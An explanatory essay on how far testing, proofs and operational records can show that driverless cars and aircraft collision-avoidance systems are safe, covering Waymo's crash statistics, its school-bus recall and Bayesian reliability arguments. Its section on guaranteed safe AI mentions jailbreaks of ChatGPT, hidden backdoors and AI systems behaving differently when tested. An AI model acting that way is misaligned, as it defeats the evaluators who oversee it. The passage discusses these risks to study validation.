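Even within one city, some streets are much more dangerous than others. Imagine that human drivers have one crash per million miles in quiet districts and five in busy ones, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet ones. Their average is 1.8. For a driverless taxi that does 70% of its driving in busy districts, the right human benchmark is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.8. If the taxi has two crashes per million miles, its crash rate is slightly above the city average but 47% below that of human drivers on the same mix of streets.

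Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way, using the miles its cars drive in each small area. It can't adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low for a taxi service that does more night driving than ordinary motorists.

The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven only a limited distance. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA warned that the software might drive a vehicle into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A good record on city streets doesn't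 show how often such failures happen on freeways.

Waymo also combines the miles from every software version it has used without a driver. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so a version in use for five weeks would cover 10 million miles. If that version had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, it would be expected to have about two, with a 12% chance of having none. A bad version could be released and replaced without visibly changing the total. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and relies on testing before release to judge each version.

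Finally, the benchmark covers all human drivers, including impaired and inattentive ones. Waymo can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is involved in 41% of US fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious-injury crashes and never overlapped, removing those crashes would cut the expected number from 58 to 27. Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer, with a lower limit of 67%. This rough calculation is generous to the human drivers, because it removes the impaired drivers' crashes but keeps their miles.

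Vehicle age is another possible explanation, since newer cars have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. They had 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so vehicle age made little difference.

### Independent checks and criticism

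The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred under manual control, along with two that had no usable description. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case.

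They judged that 64 crashes of driverless Waymos met this standard, over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% below the rate for human drivers, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% if chance is the only source of error. The judgement about calling the police adds uncertainty, but even if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, its rate would have been 36% lower than the human rate.

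Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers only injury crashes, spans a longer period and uses a human benchmark weighted towards the streets its cars use. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and it compared Waymo with human drivers from the whole urban area.

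IIHS objected more to the quality of the public data than to Waymo's conclusion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven vehicles, and that Waymos rear-ended others 91% less often. This counts against some critics' suspicion that driverless cars brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to run into them, although 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. A reporter for Understanding AI read descriptions of 78 injury or airbag crashes for *Human drivers keep crashing into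 Waymos* and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymos also drive some of their miles with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in a Waymo are 95% below the benchmark. It also counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that cities with Waymos have not become safer. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. The article reports a 2.6% rise in injuries, but its own counts give 0.4%.

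City totals are a poor test of Waymo's effect. The company drove at most 40 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. Even if all those miles were in San Francisco and replaced human driving, Waymo's published rates imply only about 85 fewer police-reported injury crashes, or about 3% of the city's yearly injuries. The total can change by that much from year to year by chance. An objection based on city totals is stronger against the claim that Waymo is already making whole cities safer than against its crash rate per mile.

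### Stopped school buses

A low crash rate can hide a fault that rarely leads to a crash. In the US, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles repeatedly drove past such buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains the cause of the fault. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. The company validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the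 fault and no collisions.

Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, lists 19 school bus passing violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had written to reassure the district. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, but violations continued after the installation was complete. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in early December but declined requests from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

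That month, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Correcting the car's predictions would not have prevented this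 violation, because the human assistant made the error.

In March the NTSB began investigating another Austin case, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

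According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. At the earlier Austin rate, ten school weeks would have produced about 15 violations, so zero is very unlikely to be chance if cameras and police were as active as before. But the recall report doesn't include the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often the cars fail to stop or compare them with human drivers.

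Waymo responded to its cars' continuing failures to stop for school buses by telling The Independent that the cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. This is good evidence about pedestrian injuries in general, but none of the violations in the recall report led to a collision, so Waymo would have had the same crash record if its cars had stopped for every bus. Failures to stop for school buses therefore need to be counted separately.

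Other failures don't appear in crash data. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government, even though a delay could be fatal.

### The Cruise dragging accident

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that it dragged her and probably injured her further.

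In a record like Waymo's, this would count as one serious-injury crash started by another driver. The entry could be the same if the car had stayed where it stopped, because each crash is counted once, under its worst injury. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, so the fault could stay hidden until someone was trapped under a car. Finding it before then would require testing what the car does after a collision.

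Teoh and colleagues write that this accident and a 2018 crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. They could not compare Cruise's overall record with that of human drivers. They identified 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but had no suitable mileage figures for calculating a crash rate.

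### Aviation's collision record

Aviation has a much longer record than driverless cars. Katz and colleagues report that between 1970 and 2025, traffic grew eightfold while the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to one per 650 million flight hours. With today's traffic, that is one collision every eight or nine years, so a single accident noticeably changes the rate.

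TCAS, which came into wide use in the mid-1990s, probably accounts for part of the improvement. But controllers also began to see aircraft altitudes on their screens in the 1970s, and later gained automatic conflict warnings. Training and procedures got better too. Katz and colleagues therefore call TCAS an important contributor, not the sole cause.

Simulation can't precisely separate the effect of TCAS from that of the other changes either. The estimates cited earlier for how much TCAS cuts collision risk range from a factor of about 8, with one aircraft equipped, to 62, with both. All the other changes together would account for a factor of only 1.6 if the real effect of TCAS were 62, but about 12 if it were 8.

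Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers on the same streets over the same period. TCAS has no such comparison group among large airliners because they all have to carry it, and airliners that flew before the requirement did so under a different system of air traffic control.

The jet in the January 2025 collision near Washington carried TCAS but was too low for it to issue an instruction to climb or descend. A count of collisions involving aircraft with TCAS would include the accident, but a count of collisions in which TCAS gave such an instruction would omit it, and so would miss the danger at heights where the system is designed not to give one. The worldwide average of one collision per 650 million hours can't reveal that danger either, because nearly all of those hours are at greater heights.

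## Weighing simulation, operational record and proof against one another

A proof covers every case in a model, simulation samples cases from a model, and an operational record samples what has already happened in the real world. The three can give very different figures and all be correct. In Jeannin and colleagues' first check of the ACAS X table, 8% of the points fell outside the proved safe region, but Holland and colleagues' simulations gave a risk ratio of only 1.48%. The first figure gives equal weight to every combination of heights and speeds and is calculated as if no further advisory would follow. The second comes from simulated encounters meant to resemble real traffic, in which ACAS X could correct an earlier advisory with a later one. Neither figure shows how pilots really respond to advisories, which engineers learned from the operational record.

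A second kind of evidence helps most when it rests on different assumptions from the first. For example, TCAS gives no avoidance instructions below 1,000 feet, and simulations with the US encounter model could not have revealed the danger of this because the model also leaves out those heights.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect critical airliner systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in any given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

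*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. If every jet airliner in the world carried the system, flying a combined 75 million hours a year, the first failure would take 133 years.

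Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no opinion and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

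Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

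Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and take the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong together about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. To show that the errors are independent, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

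Experiments provide evidence against the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes one in which such programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the data estimated that three voting versions were 5 to 9 times as reliable as one, whereas in Butler and Finelli's example, independence would make them more than 300,000 times as reliable. One reason for the gap is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

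Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it so heavily. ACAS X is already in this position because, as Katz and colleagues explain, it is the last of three layers, after route planning and the separation that controllers and pilots maintain. In Espindle and colleagues' simulations, aircraft without TCAS would have a near mid-air collision about once in 20,000 flight hours, and a collision avoidance system only has to prevent most of these. Resolving all of 200 such encounters would support a claim that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of them. It is harder to show that the system rarely causes a near mid-air collision, because it could do so in any of the far more numerous encounters that would have ended safely. A driverless car has no controller keeping other traffic away from it, so the car itself must meet much more of the requirement.

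### How much other evidence adds

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone; they also consider who built the system, how, and what has been proved about it. Littlewood and Strigini examined what an assessor can conclude from a developer's past successes. If all *n* earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next product will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. This is probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

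Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce the number of mistakes in proofs, but not the risk that the formal description behind a proof leaves something out. Bridge builders allow for what their models omit by making the bridge stronger than the calculation requires. Software seldom has an equivalent of this extra strength, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable load gets too high.

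An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence, starting with a belief based on the developer's history and updating it after a long test without failures. The combined evidence justifies only slightly more confidence than either piece alone. A thousand hours of testing can leave the assessor with even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing only if the assessor essentially believed this before the test began.

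Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program judging each run would recognise every failure. They were disappointed that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also explained that the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and the evidence available, contrary to a common reading of their first paper that it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The requirements for some systems had moved further beyond what could be validated. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail less than once in 10 million demands, and the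 one for the EPR, a reactor design later proposed for use in Britain, less than once in a billion.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, there is little data about them, so the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

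*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Kalra and Paddock's question of how many miles a driverless car must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The rate to demonstrate, *p*, is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The developer has aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, *ε*, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor's main belief is that the car has met this goal with probability *θ*.

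A car whose true rate is *x* has a probability of (1 − *x*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without a death, and this falls as *x* rises. The least favourable prior therefore puts all of *θ* at exactly *ε*, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where the car is slightly worse than human drivers but has the best chance, for a car that fails the requirement, of getting through the test. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

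*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds here are *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ divided by (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for such small rates they are very close to [*θ*/(1 − *θ*)] × e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)). Setting this equal to 19 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

The denominator is 0.000000010791. When *θ* is 0.9, the numerator is ln(2.11), or 0.747, so the car needs 69 million miles. When *θ* is 0.1, the numerator is ln(171), or 5.14, so the car needs 476 million. The failure-free rule gives 275 million, almost the same as this method gives for an assessor who starts with even odds.

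In the failure-free rule, 95% confidence means that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that this particular car has at least a 95% chance of being as safe as human drivers, given the prior belief. After 275 million miles without a death, a sceptic with a *θ* of 0.1 could conclude only that this chance is at least 68%.

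The method also prevents an assessor from claiming too much. The guaranteed confidence that the car has met the stricter goal *ε* never rises above *θ*, however many miles it drives without a death, because the assessor's belief allows for a death rate just above *ε*.

### What one death does to the calculation

If someone dies during the test, the least favourable prior places *θ* at the lowest physically possible rate instead of at *ε*. A death is very unlikely at such a low rate, so it counts heavily against the belief that the car has met its goal. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest rate at one death in a million billion miles, since even a car with perfect software can have a tyre or engine fail on a highway. Their formula gives these distances for 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers.

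| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalra and Paddock's rule | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.1 | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.5 | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| Conservative inference, *θ* = 0.9 | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

Much of the increase comes from allowing for such a low rate. If the assessor could defend the belief that a car meeting its goal has a rate of exactly *ε*, one death would raise the distance for a *θ* of 0.9 to 496 million miles instead of 1.56 billion.

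Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles by June 2026. An assessor who had started with a *θ* of 0.9 would now have almost no guaranteed confidence that the cars match human drivers, and less than 2% even with the rate fixed at *ε*. This does not mean the cars are dangerous. If they met the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.03, so two fatal crashes make it very unlikely that they do. The assessor's only stated belief was about that goal, so the assessor gets almost no guaranteed confidence from the method even if the cars are five or ten times as safe as human drivers. To get more, the assessor would have to state and defend a further belief, such as one about the chance that the rate is below half the human one.

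### Where the prior belief could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on a safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as a simple program that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional means, and simulated driving without failures would add to their confidence.

An assessor can turn a proof into a number by adding up the doubts about it. Suppose the assessor allows a 2% chance that the proof is mistaken and an 8% chance that its model omits something important. If the car is sure to meet its goal when the proof is correct and the model omits nothing important, *θ* is at least 90%, whether or not the two doubts are related. Simulation needs a similar allowance for the chance that real traffic includes dangerous scenarios the simulator never generates.

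The saving of 206 million miles depends on prior confidence, *θ*, that the system's death rate is below *ε*. To support that confidence, Zhao and colleagues propose looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a *θ* of 0.9 would require eight earlier systems that all met the goal. But by the failure-free rule, confirming that just one of them had a death rate below *ε* would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, far more driving than the method would save. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to justify such confidence at the very low rate in their example. They expect the method to be more practical where requirements are looser, as for vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural sites.

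Experts also find such beliefs hard to put into numbers. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is difficult to get an expert to give even one or two failure rates with a level of confidence in each.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, makes a different objection, that conservative Bayesian inference assumes the same failure rate for every mile. In an invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles in five kinds of operating conditions without an accident. Conservative inference raises the confidence that the accident rate is at most 0.002 per mile from 41% to 54%. A model with a separate rate for each kind of conditions instead lowers it to 36%, so conservative inference gives the more optimistic result in this example.

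The detailed model gives lower confidence because the cars drove in the most dangerous conditions more often than expected. This raises the model's estimate of the share of future driving in those conditions from 10% to about 23%. That is reasonable if the test miles resemble later use, but if a company had deliberately tested its cars on difficult roads, the same calculation would lower confidence in them because of that choice. Popov's main point holds either way. A company could collect millions of miles on easy roads, and a calculation that uses only the total would not reveal it.

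### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want validation to rely much more on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous AI systems. Testers may miss serious failures, as when users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A developer could hide a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make its test results poor evidence of how it will behave later.

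Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the model. The result can be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model has to include every future effect relevant to safety, and where those effects are uncertain it should, if feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few.

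Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also suggest combining components that fail independently, such as detectors that use different sensors. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

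Critics doubt that anyone can build such guarantees for systems that act in the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, observes that drones do not come with proofs that they cannot crash, nor DNA synthesis machines with proofs that nobody can use them to make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so several should already exist if they were remotely practical. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and would prefer to spend the effort on analysing particular threats directly.

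*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's co-authors, treats these two critiques as the most substantial. Defenders of the approach argue that a world model can support a guarantee without being entirely accurate. They also propose monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching the system to a safe mode if any appear.

The work on aircraft and cars supports part of each side's case. Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions for ACAS X are the kind of proof that Dickson says is missing, but they cover only an intruder that flies straight at a constant vertical speed. The proof for a braking monitor can remain valid even if its model is inaccurate, as long as engineers assume weaker brakes and slower reactions than the car really has, though the car will sometimes brake needlessly. Simulation also depends on a model of the world, but that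 model is harder to get right because it must reflect how often each event happens, while a proof needs only to include every event that can happen.

Erring on the side of caution works less well in the air. If the model includes every manoeuvre the other aircraft can physically make, many ordinary encounters become potential collisions, and the system would have to alert in all of them. An airliner also has no equivalent of stopping at the side of the road. Even for a car, engineers need an accurate model to know which fallback mode is safe. The Cruise car in San Francisco followed a sensible fallback by pulling over after a collision, but a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

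### Safety cases

Developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, such as "the car will not hit a stationary obstacle when it has room to stop", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a car with a braking monitor, a proof could show that the monitor's rule is correct. Track tests and simulation could show that the sensors measure distance accurately enough, and maintenance records could show that the brakes perform as the proof assumes. The operational record could reveal hazards that nobody had considered. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for each claim. Developers who follow it are expected to keep the safety case up to date.

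The layout shows reviewers which assumption each claim depends on, but not how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Bishop and colleagues examined a habit they had seen among engineers. An expert who is 99% sure that a component fails less than once in 100,000 demands may think it safe to assume a failure rate below one in 1,000. In the worst case, though, the component fails once in 100,000 demands if the expert is right and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about one in 100. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to one in a million would make almost no difference.

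Sizewell B is an example of how a safety case can deal with such doubt. Its designers had required the software that shuts the reactor down to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to support this figure. Reviewers then went back to the safety case for the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup. They found that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 demands, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the backup.

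The regulators accepted that figure based on how the software had been developed and an extensive analysis of its code. After they licensed the reactor, statistical testing supported the figure with high confidence. Testing is practical at this level because 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody had said how confident the regulators were when they licensed the reactor, or how confident they needed to be.

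### What authorities accept

ACAS X reached regulators through an industry standard. According to Katz and colleagues, its designers presented safety and alerting results to committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions and aircraft operators. Others in the community often evaluate such a system independently. Once the committees agree, the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish a standard that includes the decision logic as computer code. The FAA and its European counterpart then issue orders telling manufacturers how to build compliant units, and each manufacturer must also get approval to install its unit on a particular type of aircraft.

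Under this arrangement, manufacturers do not each train their own design, so the committees can examine one fixed design in depth. The main evidence is simulation, supported by flight tests. The designers compare ACAS X with TCAS instead of trying to show an extremely low failure rate through testing.

For airliner software in general, authorities do not ask for a measured failure rate. The standard DO-178C sets out how to develop and check software, with more work for more critical functions. It warns that following these steps does not justify assigning the software a failure rate. It also offers no guidance on statistical methods for predicting one, because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini criticised the previous version for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.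 In 2011 they noted that others had drawn the opposite lesson from their work and had cited it to defend the standard.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a statistical argument from past use, often called "proven in use". According to Daniels and Tudor, an advisory annex lists how many failure-free hours of operation existing software needs for each of four safety levels. At 95% confidence, the lowest level requires 3 million hours and the highest requires 3 billion, which equals 40 years of the world's jet traffic. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Even if the cars had run one unchanged version of the software with no dangerous failures, that would be enough for the lowest level but not for the second, which requires 30 million.

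Daniels and Tudor consider such arguments unsafe however long the record is. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would work for about 35,000 hours and then fail on the first leap day. A million copies running for an hour each would not reveal the fault either, unless one ran on that date. Hours of use are therefore good evidence only if they include the conditions that matter, which is also Popov's objection to counting miles.

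Neither standard fits a trained neural network well, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour back to written requirements. The National Academies suggest giving more weight to techniques such as monitoring the system while it runs and measuring how uncertain its outputs are. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifying aircraft systems that use neural networks would require new regulatory processes, which could build on the experience with ACAS X.

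EU and UN rules require approval before an automated vehicle goes on sale, and allow simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so NHTSA relies more on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the cars are on the road, as it did when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses.

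## Releasing in stages and validating each new version

Developers can't prove by test driving alone that a driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do. They usually start with a few cars in one place and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. They replaced the usual claim about a failure rate with a claim that the system will get through its next period of use without a mishap, such as a serious accident caused by its driving.

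This claim is easier to support because a system can fall short of its target and still be unlikely to fail soon. A car that causes a serious accident on average once every 10 million miles may be far worse than its developer wants, but it has a 99% chance of driving the next 100,000 miles without one.

### The confidence horizon

The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states one belief, that with probability *θ* the system has no dangerous design faults and will never cause a mishap. Otherwise it has some unknown chance of a mishap on each trip. Suppose it has completed *T* trips without one, and the question is whether it will complete another *kT*. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system would have got through the first *T* trips. It would get through all of them, past and future, with probability *x*ᵏ⁺¹. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of no mishap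 in the next *kT* trips is

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*]

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. If *x* is close to 1, the faults are so rare that they will probably cause no mishap later either. If *x* is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have had a mishap already. The worst value lies between these extremes. For *θ* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, it is about 0.69, which gives 0.911/0.969, or 94%.

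A year without a mishap therefore supports 94% confidence that the same fleet will go another five years without one. An assessor with a *θ* of 0.9 could already be 90% confident before the first trip, so the record adds only four percentage points. It adds more when the prediction covers a shorter period, and confidence in one further year without a mishap is 97%.

Bishop and colleagues use "confidence horizon" to mean the length of future use for which the required confidence is reached. The table gives it for 95% confidence, as a multiple of the time already completed.

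| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults | Horizon for a fleet of constant size | Horizon for a fleet growing at a constant rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet because it completes the same number of trips sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. The horizon *h* after time *t* satisfies (*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², so *h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*. With *k* = 5, *h* is 1.45*t*, which is about 17 months at the end of the first year and 7.2 years at the end of the fifth. If a second identical factory opens at the end of the fifth year, the horizon drops to 5.8 years.

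A company can use the same arithmetic to choose the size of its next stage. With *k* = 5, two months of clean driving by 100 cars supports ten more months with 100 cars, or two more months with 500.

### What the horizon depends on

The calculation holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, and each trip carries the same independent chance of a mishap. A single mishap caused by the system voids the argument, because a system with no dangerous faults could not have caused it.

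The prior confidence also needs support. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of expensive, carefully checked software that was badly flawed. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. They consider high confidence plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for a car on public roads.

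For such a car, the assessor can replace "no dangerous faults" with a very low mishap rate. A rate of one mishap in a billion miles adds a risk of only 1% over the next 10 million miles, so the calculation still roughly works. Over longer distances the calculation stops working, because even an acceptable car will eventually have a mishap. A car that exactly meets a target of one mishap in 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million miles and a 50% chance by 70 million. The method therefore suits the early months of a release, before the fleet has driven far enough for ordinary crash statistics to be informative.

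### Carrying evidence to a new version or city

Driverless cars rarely stay unchanged for long. Zhao and colleagues extended their earlier example to cover such changes. In that example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car meets its goal of a hundredth of the human death rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor is 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then releases a new version, and the assessor has confidence *φ* that it is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies if the cars move to a new city with the same software.

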